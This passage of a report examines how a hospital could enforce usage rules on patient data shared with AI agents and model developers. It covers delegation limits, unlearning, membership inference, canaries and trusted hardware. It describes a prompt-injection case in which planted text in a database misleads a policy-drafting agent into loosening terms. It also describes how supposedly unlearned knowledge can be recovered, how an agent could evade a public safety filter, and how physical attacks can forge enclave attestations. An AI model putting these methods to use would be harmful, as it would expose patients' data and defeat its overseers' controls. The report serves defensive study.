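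Lee and Lee leave this problem open. They suggest a gateway that would check each message from a parent against the sub-agent's limits, or labels that stay with the data as it moves through the parent. AgenticRei already intercepts messages between agents to check what the sender may do, but it doesn't check what the recipient may know. In the hospital's case, either control would have to run at the institute.

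In many delegation systems, whoever holds a credential can pass on any part of it. Lee and Lee argue that the owner of the data should set the maximum authority, which the holder can then narrow further.

| | Holder sets the limits | Data owner sets a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent presents | A token that carries its rights | Signed evidence of who it is and who delegated to it |
| Rights come from | The token | The agreement, at each request |
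| Cutting off one sub-agent | Revoke its token | Amend the agreement |
| Working offline | Possible | Impossible, because every action needs a decision |

In one example, the owner of a certificate of origin lets sub-agents read only the public trade facts, only for customs clearance, and only one level below the main agent. These limits allow a sub-agent to check product codes but not to look up the recipient's identity. The decision point determines a sub-agent's level by counting the signatures in the chain of delegation.

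The ceiling gives the hospital a say that a holder's credential doesn't, and the hospital could set it without knowing how the institute organises its agents. However, nobody has evaluated the design or measured how often it would block a sensible division of work. ODRL has no term for the ceiling, and the ceiling doesn't prevent data from being pasted into prompts.

### Leases for agents that change

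An agent can also change while its permission stays the same. It may learn a new procedure, gain a tool or switch to a different model, so the hospital may be trusting an agent it never assessed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a lease, a limited permission that specifies a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, the permitted kinds of effect and a maximum number of actions.

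The lease comes with two fixed boundaries. The "transition envelope" lists the changes that the permission can survive. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. The "effect ceiling", B, is the most that the agent may ever do under the grant. At any moment t, the agent's active authority is the part of the proposed authority that lies within the ceiling:

```text
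P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B
```

For example, the hospital could let the institute's agent make 500 queries and save results in the study's folder. The lease might remain valid if the agent adds notes to its memory but end if the agent gains a tool with internet access. The lease could also end when the agent moves from analysing results to publishing them. Zhang and Zhang stress this last case because the task has new consequences even though no part of the agent has changed.

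Like Shajari's ACCA, the scheme raises or lowers an agent's authority according to evidence about the agent. Zhang and Zhang warn that evidence the agent produces itself, such as a record of completed tasks, can justify more authority only up to the ceiling. Only the user can raise the ceiling, through a new grant, so that the agent's own evidence cannot help raise it.

They prove that no change to the agent can produce effects beyond the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and correctly bounds what it can do. Sub-agents must also receive no more authority than their parents. The work is purely formal, and they don't measure how often leases would interrupt harmless changes. They also don't cover the flow of information between permitted actions, so a lease wouldn't stop a parent agent from pasting diagnoses into a prompt either.

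### Agents that draft the rules

Several research systems use language models to write ODRL policies or describe datasets. Lee and Lee examined the evaluations of four such systems and found no step in which anyone authorised the output for use. Authorisation matters in a data space because the decision point enforces whatever policy the provider publishes.

Suppose the hospital has an agent inspect its database and draft the terms for sharing it. A column name or sample value that the agent reads could contain an instruction to loosen the terms. By planting such an instruction, the institute could loosen the policy that governs its own agents. Lee and Lee call this the "authorship hazard". Their principle is that an agent may be subject to a policy but must never be its author, meaning the party that puts it into force. An agent can write a draft, but the publishing system accepts the draft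 only with a person's single-use approval of that exact text. The agent can still mislead the person who approves it.

The hardest change to notice is one that doesn't alter the policy's wording, because it looks to a reviewer like a corrected label. For example, the agreement on certificates of origin requires the provider to suppress class F2. If an agent moves the recipient's name from F2 to F0, the public class, the filter removes two fields instead of three and leaves the name in.

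Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to this agreement. They evaluated 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit, and compared the duties. They then ran a program that looks for loosened rules in the policy text. Its conditions could be read narrowly, so that it flags a prohibition only if somebody deletes it, for example, or broadly, so that it flags any weakening.

| Type of edit | Edits | Changed authorization or duties | Missed, narrow reading | Missed, broad reading |
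|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | 84 | 69 | 33 | 0 |
| Field label only | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Of the 90 edits, 75 had an effect. All six relabellings changed what was permitted and narrowed a duty, and each made 64 or 80 previously denied requests acceptable. The text check could not catch them because they did not change the text. A revised check caught all six because it sends every label change to a reviewer. The broad reading caught every harmful change to the text but also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

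Every flagged draft takes up reviewers' time. Lee and Lee simulated a central team in which each reviewer handles 20 drafts per period. With the revised check, the data space needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participants, depending on how many drafts participants submitted. Even at the lowest submission rate, a space with 5,000 participants would need 37 to 50 reviewers. At the middle rate, three central reviewers could serve 100 to 250 participants. They could serve about 292 if participants reviewed their own policies and sent the central team only changes to labels, shared vocabulary and the checker.

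These staffing figures are based on the narrow reading and an older set of 380 drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks. The revised check sent 71.1% of those drafts to a person. Lee and Lee extrapolate that this share would fall to 2.8% if 99% of drafts were harmless and few of them changed a label. They did not measure how much review the broad reading would require.

The 90 edits are also constructed examples, chosen by Lee and Lee to cover ways of weakening one agreement, so the figure of 75 doesn't estimate how often agents draft harmful policies. They applied each edit separately, so the test leaves out combinations of edits, and they used their own evaluator instead of the connector's. Most importantly, they counted an edit as caught once the program had sent it to a reviewer, and no one has yet tested whether reviewers would recognise a harmful relabelling.

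## Usage rules for data that a model is trained on

A gateway can block an agent's next query, and a label on the hospital's records can be carried over to a saved summary. Neither method works on what a trained model has learned from the records, because that is spread over the model's weights.

The developer can't remove a record's influence by subtracting the changes it made to the weights. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, which is its prediction of how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next patient's actual stay, x:

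```text
w ← w + 0.5 × (x − w)

Patient A (10 days), then patient B (20 days):   0 → 5 → 12.5
Patient B only:                                  0 → 10
```

Patient A's record moved the weight up by 5. Subtracting 5 from the final 12.5 gives 7.5, but training without patient A would have given 10. The subtraction fails because the size of B's step depended on the weight after A's step. A large language model has billions of weights, and each of its many training steps depends on all the earlier ones.

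### Reservations on the public web

The hospital's records were never on the public web, but most experience with rules for training data comes from there. The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. A site that objects to AI training might publish this:

```text
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

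User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

In the first two lines, the site owner asks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay away from the whole site. In the rest, the owner admits all other crawlers but asks their operators to use the pages for search and not for training. The network company Cloudflare created *Content-Signal* as an addition to robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt alone can't separate training from indexing, state a price or verify that a program calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

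The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, deals with text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. A site's owner reserves the mining rights and can link to an ODRL policy with terms for a licence:

```json
[{
  "location": "/articles/",
  "tdm-reservation": 1,
  "tdm-policy": "address-of-an-odrl-policy"
}]
```

These signals differ in status:

| Signal | What it can express | Status in late 2026 |
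|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 2022 |
| Content Signals | Separate choices for search, AI answers and training | Cloudflare's own extension |
| TDMRep | A reservation, with a link to ODRL terms | Report of a W3C community group, not a W3C standard |
| Really Simple Licensing | Licence terms and prices | Industry specification |
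| IETF AI Preferences | A shared vocabulary for AI uses | Draft |

The IETF's work could eventually replace several competing vocabularies, but it is going slowly. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gives August 2026 as the target for two documents, one defining the vocabulary and one explaining how to attach preferences to web pages. The draft of the second document has expired. The August version of the first, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus in the working group. By then the group had removed many contentious terms and was making little progress between meetings, according to IETF meeting minutes (2026).

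Few sites use any of these signals. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports an October 2026 crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. TDMRep was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any country, so the ODRL route is almost unused.

Site owners often don't choose for themselves whether to opt out. When a vendor's software writes the opt-out by default, 60 to 95% of its sites have one, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on. A missing opt-out is therefore weak evidence that the owner consents. Copyright holders may have even less say. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that they can't always influence the robots.txt file of the site that shows their work.

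### Legal force in the EU

The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone to mine content they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has appropriately reserved that use, such as in machine-readable form for online content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market from 2 August 2025 to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

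A valid reservation therefore has legal force, even when it is a file that crawlers can ignore, but it is hard to know what makes one valid. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols in December 2025, but Lawenda found that it had not published one by October 2026. Courts have also reached different results. A Dutch court ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, while the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In Hamburg, a lower court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might be enough, and the appeal court called the question disputed. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice will rule on 17 December 2026 in the Hamburg case, a photographer's claim against the maker of a dataset of 5.85 billion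 image-text pairs.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the mining exception covers the training of AI models. The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice may not settle this. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, concludes that training involves acts of reproduction. But according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Maciej Szpunar recommends rejecting the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the claimant's articles.

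Research organisations have their own exception, which *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) describes as broader than the general one and says an opt-out can't override. Lawenda adds that, under the directive, contract terms can't override it either. So the research institute could mine an article on the hospital's website for scientific research even if the hospital had reserved the rights. It would still have to follow the four rules on patient records, because a copyright exception doesn't affect data protection law or medical confidentiality.

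### Do crawlers obey?

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues built two websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, one with a general rule and the other by naming them. They logged every request for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot, which collects pages for the public archive Common Crawl. Bytespider read robots.txt but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading it.

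The researchers then asked AI assistants to fetch the pages. The assistants built by OpenAI and Meta followed robots.txt. Of 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never requested the file and only one reliably read and followed it.

Larger counts come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licences and so benefits from concern about disobedient crawlers:

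| Period | What TollBit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Requests by all AI bots | 3.3% bypassed robots.txt |
| April to June 2025 | Requests by all AI bots | 13.26% |
| October to December 2025 | Page scrapes by all AI bots | 30% |
| January to June 2026, Europe | AI page fetchers seen | About 15% reached a barred page |

The first two figures are from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), and Digiday reported the third. The last figure is from PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). It is a share of fetchers, not of requests, so the table doesn't show that compliance improved in 2026.

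The last row also leaves out training crawlers, because it covers only programs that load a page when somebody asks an assistant a question. TollBit counts every visit these programs make to a barred page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to such visits by ChatGPT-User, whereas Anthropic has promised that all three of its crawlers will obey the file. The best evidence here on training crawlers is still the small test by Liu and colleagues, in which most large developers' crawlers obeyed robots.txt.

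A site's text can end up in a model even when crawlers follow the site's rules. Common Crawl is the main source of web data for training, but many sites that block AI crawlers by name don't block its crawler, CCBot. Among such sites in Lawenda's study, the share that also block CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Text from the rest can reach a developer through Common Crawl's archive. Server logs also record who fetched a page, but not what happened to it afterwards.

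Some site owners now refuse crawlers' requests instead of relying on robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on domains that are new to its network. This is ordinary access control with an enforcement point in front of the site. It can stop a crawler that Cloudflare recognises, but it has no effect on copies that a developer already has.

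### Exact unlearning by sharded training

A developer can certainly remove a record's influence by training the model again from scratch without it. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). Suppose a developer wants to predict readmissions from 10,000 patient records:

1. It divides the records at random into 10 shards of 1,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
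3. To make a prediction, it runs all ten models and takes a vote or an average.
4. When a patient withdraws consent, it deletes the record and retrains only the model for that patient's shard, on the remaining 999 records.

The other nine models can stay as they are because they were not trained on the record. The deletion is exact because the developer trains the new model with the same procedure it would have used if the record had never been in the shard. Retraining this one model takes about a tenth as much computation as full retraining. The developer can reduce the computation further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training data one at a time and saving a copy of the model before each addition. Retraining then starts from the copy saved just before the slice containing the deleted record was added.

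The saving shrinks if many patients withdraw at once. When k randomly chosen patients do so, the developer can expect to retrain about this many shards:

```text
10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

k = 1     →  1 shard
k = 10    →  6.5 shards
k = 30    →  9.6 shards
```

Bourtoule and colleagues found that retraining was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as training from scratch on two simple tasks. On a harder image recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

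Accuracy falls because each model learns from a tenth of the data. If 30 of the 10,000 patients have a rare heart condition, each model is trained on about three of them. That may be too few to learn anything about the condition, and a vote among ten such models doesn't help much. The lower accuracy may be acceptable for a readmission predictor. But a large language model needs far more text than one small shard can supply, and running ten such models for every answer would be expensive.

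The hospital's rule covers all of its records, and random sharding would not help because every shard would contain some of them. A developer that trains on data from ten hospitals could instead give each hospital its own shard. On 31 January, it would discard that hospital's model and keep the other nine without retraining. Each model would reflect one hospital's patients and practices, which may make it less accurate elsewhere. If the hospital's records are the only training data, the developer would have to delete the whole model to achieve exact deletion.

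### Approximate unlearning

Most developers of language models have to start from a model they already trained in the ordinary way. Approximate unlearning changes its weights directly. In one common method, the developer continues training with two sets of text, the data to remove (the forget set) and a sample of everything else (the retain set):

```text
minimise   loss(retain set) − λ × loss(forget set)
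```

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model toward worse predictions on the forget set, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too small, the model still reproduces the records. If it is too large, the model also loses related knowledge, so an attempt to remove one patient's prescriptions may damage what it has learned about heart drugs. Unlike exact unlearning, the method doesn't guarantee that the result resembles a model trained without the records.

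Several studies have tested whether unlearning actually removes knowledge from a model. The simplest test is to rephrase the question or set up a role-play. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how this can reveal knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten on a standard benchmark. *REBEL* (2026) automates the search for such prompts by repeatedly varying them and building on those that work best. It recovered knowledge that leading unlearning methods had supposedly removed, and found that standard scores can substantially underestimate how much is recoverable.

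A tougher test of unlearning is to train the model a little more. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on part of the forget set, or on related text, brought back the rest. In one of these, Deeb and Roger (2025) applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, so that the model could not infer some from the others, then retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. This restored 88% of the model's original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test using data only loosely related to the forget set, which an attacker could run without any of the original records.

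Forgotten knowledge can even return by accident. Operators often save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before heavy rounding and 83% after it. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can cancel the change.

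Approximate unlearning can still make accidental disclosure less likely when outsiders use the model through an online service, since they can't retrain it. It protects the hospital much less against the developer, which has the weights and can run any of these tests.

### Membership inference

If the hospital suspects that a company has trained a model on its records without permission, it could try membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a model's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other data. They tested the method on models from commercial services run by Google and Amazon, using datasets that included hospital discharges, and found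 that the models could be vulnerable.

For a language model, the simplest version compares the loss on record x with a threshold τ:

```text
conclude "trained on x"   if   loss(model, x) < τ
```

The false-positive rate is the probability that the test reaches this conclusion about a model whose developer didn't train on x. Lowering the threshold reduces this rate but makes the test miss more real cases. A court would want to know the rate, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the hospital can't establish it. The hospital would have to run the test on versions of the model trained without its data, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model. The hospital could instead measure the rate on records written after the training ended, but these may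 mention newer drugs and procedures, so the test might only be detecting the records' date.

A second problem is that similar patients have similar records. If the developer lawfully trained on another hospital's record of a 74-year-old with heart failure and diabetes, the model may also predict this hospital's record of such a patient unusually well. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests frequently misclassify these similar records as training data. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of records that a model has memorised but can't reliably identify which of them the developer used.

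The accused developer may also produce contrary evidence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how a model's owner can construct a plausible training history that omits the disputed record and still leads to the same model, to within a small error. This also weakens audits, because a training log without the hospital's records doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on them.

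Membership inference is still useful. A developer that tests its own model knows which records it used, so it can measure the false-positive rate and find out how much the model leaks. The hospital can treat a positive result as a reason to demand an audit, but it has no guarantee of the test's false-positive rate.

### Planted markers

The hospital can get a guaranteed rate if it prepares before releasing the records. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend planting random text, known as a canary:

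1. The hospital generates 1,000 random reference codes in the same format.
2. It picks one at random, inserts it into the records and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When it wants to test a model, it measures the loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the developer never trained on the records, the planted code is no different from the others, so every rank is equally likely:

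```text
P(planted code ranks k-th or better | not trained on it) = k / 1000
```

The false-positive rate is 0.1% if the hospital accuses the developer only when the planted code ranks first among the 1,000 candidates, and 1% if it accepts any place in the top ten. These rates hold for any model and any other training data, because the hospital itself chose the code at random. If the hospital plants two codes independently and requires each to rank first among its own 1,000 candidates, the rate falls to one in a million.

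The guarantee covers only false accusations. A code that appears once in a large training set may leave no measurable trace. Repeating the code makes it easier to detect, but also easier for a developer to find and delete. The hospital also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each code, which some online services don't reveal. It should put the code in an administrative field, because an invented diagnosis could distort the heart failure study.

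If each recipient gets a different code, the code also indicates whose copy ended up in a model. But the hospital can treat the result as evidence against a recipient only if it knows that no one else had that copy.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. Watermarking involves making many small random choices throughout the data, for example between equivalent phrases, and then testing whether the model favours the chosen versions. Data extraction involves getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it is very unlikely to have produced by chance. Extraction needs no preparation, but many records never come out word for word, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the data.

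### Deletion orders and settlements

A detected breach still needs a remedy, and regulators in the United States have sometimes required companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled with the photo app company Everalbum over its use of face recognition. Everalbum had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
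- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made from the photos of users who had not expressly consented;
- any face recognition models or algorithms that it had developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to delete data that they had illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

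In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude. Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026) ranks the settlement as the largest of its kind, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' fees at roughly $101.5 million. Anthropic agreed to destroy the book files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies of them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The judge had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, so the payment was mainly for how Anthropic had obtained the books.

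According to Williams's overview from early November, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), US courts in general had still not decided whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a case about song lyrics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises the ruling as holding that memorised lyrics are infringing copies when a model reproduces them. That reasoning would apply to a patient record that a model repeats word for word, but not to one that only improved its predictions slightly.

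The Everalbum order is the more useful precedent for the hospital because it covered what the company had built from the data. A regulator still depends on the company to carry out such an order. It can see that an online service has closed, but it may not be able to tell whether the company has kept a copy of the weights, which fits on a disk. Nobody can recall a model that the developer has published for download.

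### The hospital's rules when a developer trains a model

Once the hospital has released its files, it can't prevent a breach of any of the four rules, unless the training runs in a protected environment that the developer can't alter. It can detect some of them, mostly with markers, and has to trust the developer for the rest:

| Rule | Breaches the hospital can detect | What it has to take on trust |
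|---|---|---|
| Use only for the heart failure study | The marker shows up in a model built for something else | Models that the hospital can't test; uses of the permitted model outside the study |
| Do not pass the records on | The developer's marker shows up in another company's model | Copies on which nobody trains a model |
| Delete within 30 days | The marker shows up in a model that the developer trained from scratch after 31 January | Deletion of files and backups; removal of the records' influence from the weights |
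| Notify the hospital of each use | The marker shows up in a model for which no notice arrived | Training runs whose models the hospital never sees |

The words "from scratch" matter in the third row because a developer that builds a new model on an old model's weights may carry the marker over even if it hasn't kept the files.

The hospital could check more of the developer's compliance if the deletion rule also covered models. The rule could require the developer to withdraw, by 31 January, every model trained on the records. The hospital could then check whether the developer still offered any of these models to the public, but it would have to trust the developer not to keep the weights for its own use.

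## Enforcing rules on a computer that the data consumer owns

Film studios, record labels and game publishers have spent decades trying to enforce usage rules on machines their customers own. Their method, digital rights management (DRM), is the largest test so far of whether such rules hold when the machine's owner may want to break them. The seller encrypts a film and delivers it with a licence that sets rules such as "play on these three devices". Software or a chip on the customer's device checks the licence, decrypts the film and plays it. The customer therefore owns a machine that contains the decryption key, and the seller has to stop the customer from extracting it.

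*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, predicted that copy protection would keep failing for mass-market goods. Some users will always manage to copy a widely distributed film, and one success can be enough, because an expert can pass an unprotected copy to people with no technical skill. The damage is greater when one method works on every device of the same kind, a weakness the paper calls "break once, break everywhere". DVD encryption had this weakness, and code for removing the encryption spread across websites and even T-shirts. DVDs still sold extremely well despite this technical failure.

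Protection that eventually fails can also be worth paying for. William Volckmann studied 86 computer games protected by Denuvo, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. TechSpot reports that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if someone broke the protection soon after release, and almost nothing if it held for 12 weeks. Several publishers remove Denuvo after a few months. The hospital gains much less from a delay, because a diagnosis can stay sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

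Even perfect encryption leaves a gap, because the customer has to see the film or hear the song. The digital rights group EFF explains that any digital recording must become analog before a person can perceive it, and that a device can then turn it back into a digital copy. The industry calls this the "analog hole". Someone who photographs a patient's record on a screen exploits the same gap.

The hospital is nevertheless in a better position than a film studio, partly because it gives its records to a few named organisations under contract. Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to goods that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and they expect companies to police their own networks. The hospital also benefits because software can use its records without showing them to anyone, whereas a film has to be watched. An agent can read ten thousand records on a machine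 with no screen and release a single table. The analog hole then exposes only that table, provided that the hospital can find out which program is running on the institute's machine.

### Releasing a key only to an approved program

Modern server processors can answer that question. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. The processor encrypts the memory that this area uses. It also holds a signing key that chains back to the manufacturer, and with that key it can produce an attestation, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write roughly like this:

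```text
attestation = Sign(hardware key, Hash(code), nonce)
```

Changing even one line of the program changes its hash. The nonce is a random number that the hospital chooses for each request, so the institute can't send an old attestation again. For the patient records, the process could work as follows:

1. The hospital and the institute agree on a program that contains a named model with its weights, a tool gateway and a deletion routine.
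2. The hospital's engineers inspect the source code, compile it themselves and note the hash of the result. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) describes this check for the users of a shared analysis service.
3. The hospital sends the records in encrypted form and keeps the key.
4. The institute starts the program in the protected area, and the hardware calculates the hash of the code and weights.
5. The hospital sends a nonce. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs the hash, the nonce and the public key of the pair.
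6. The hospital checks the manufacturer's signature, the nonce and the hash. If all three are correct, it encrypts the records' key with the program's public key and sends it.

Only the approved program can now open the records. If the institute removes the gateway or swaps the model, the hash no longer matches and the hospital withholds the key.

The program can then apply most of the hospital's rules on the institute's machine. Its gateway notifies the hospital of each query and otherwise lets out only results in an agreed format. Its deletion routine destroys the key on 31 January. *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (2023) proposes the same arrangement for personal data, with trusted hardware that logs each use and deletes the consumer's copy after a week.

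The deadline needs extra protection because the institute controls the machine's clock. *D-GATE* (2023) presents a design that adds attested limits on time and place to trusted hardware. Alternatively, the program could request permission from the hospital's server before each query. The server would check the hospital's clock and refuse requests after the deadline, so the institute could not use the records even if it had stopped its own clock.

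A developer could also train a model this way. If the approved program never releases the weights and answers questions only from inside the protected area, destroying the key disposes of the trained model along with the records, which deleting files alone can't do. The developer would have to accept a model that it can't copy, publish or keep.

### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the software at the start but, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains, doesn't guarantee what the machine computes afterwards. An extension called proof of execution adds signed evidence that a particular function ran on a given input and produced a given output. Neither helps if the approved program has a flaw that the hospital's engineers overlooked.

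The hash also identifies the model's weights but does not show how the model will behave. If the approved program includes the instruction "never reveal a patient's name", the attestation proves that the model received the instruction but does not guarantee that its output will comply. The hospital should therefore put the rule in the gateway's code, which the same hash covers.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attested controls on a working agent. They put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and a public safety filter inside a protected area on Amazon's cloud. Each answer came with an attestation that the filter had run. Verification failed in all 210 trials in which the researchers altered the filter's code, the attestation or the answer.

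The filter itself was much less reliable. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the attestation is equally valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and write an agent that evades it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. Their agent also used an outside company's model, so the user's text left the protected area with each request. To prevent this, the hospital would have to insist on a model that runs inside the protected area.

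The protection made responses and filtering about 25 to 38% slower. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the protected area needed much more memory. That difference, about $130 a month, is small for a hospital compared with the cost of inspecting the program.

Results can leak data even when nobody tampers with anything. In Duddu and He's example, Alice holds a note about a 54-year-old smoker with chest pain, and Bob may ask only whether the symptoms suggest stable angina. A model running in trusted hardware can still quote the note in its answer. They train the model to resist requests that would expose such data, and add a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive details. They report negligible leakage in their tests, while performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But the monitor has to recognise sensitive details even when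 they are reworded, so tests can measure how often it succeeds, but it doesn't offer a guarantee as the hash does.

The institute may want to keep its program secret, but then the hospital can't inspect it. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) describes a solution in which a small public checker runs in the protected area and verifies that the secret program contains the required controls before letting it access the data. The hospital then inspects only the checker, though this works only for rules that a checker can verify in code.

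### Confidential AI services

Apple brought attestation to a mass-market AI service in 2024. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the Apple servers that an iPhone uses when a request needs a larger model than the phone can run. The phone takes the hospital's role from above. It encrypts the request so that only servers with approved software can read it, and it checks each server's attestation against a public list of software releases. Apple can add to this list but can't remove an entry without detection.

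The servers delete a request's data after answering it. They have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, which could copy users' data by accident. Each server also discards the keys to its storage when it restarts. An independent relay hides the user's internet address, and only a few of the servers can read each request, which makes it harder to target one person.

Outside researchers can download the software for every production release, compare it with the public list and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple also publishes some of the source code. Researchers can't verify the hardware in the same way. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the guarantees are worth to users. Even users who distrust Apple have to rely on it not to certify a server that breaks the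 rules.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data if compromised now needs attestations that trace back to at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved, and that the certificate company DigiCert was providing attestation independent of Google's own.

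Duddu and He note that other organisations can rent similar hardware from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, including graphics chips that can run large models. The hospital and the institute could therefore build their approved program without Apple's resources, but they would have to design the controls for a longer task themselves. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, whereas a research agent may need to keep its notes for a month. Any tool outside the protected area also receives whatever the agent sends it.

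### The owner with a screwdriver

All these guarantees depend on the signing key staying inside the chip. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server undermine this assumption. Each uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and that the attack works on current Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail also compromises the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, which relies on those processors.

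A stolen attestation key is worse for the hospital than a single leaked record. The institute could use the stolen key to sign a statement that the approved program is running in a protected area when the records are on an ordinary computer. The hospital would see a valid signature and release the decryption key for the records.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. A remote attacker may gain that control but can't attach hardware to the server. The institute can do both because it owns the machine.

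Chip makers don't promise to stop an owner who physically attacks the computer. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD rules out a fix because physical attacks are outside the product's scope. Intel still treats them as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does fix flaws that an administrator could exploit through software, such as the one described in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. It has also issued a fix for one physical attack as an extra precaution, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The exclusion is easier to accept for the customers these products were mainly designed for, who rent servers and fear hackers or curious administrators.

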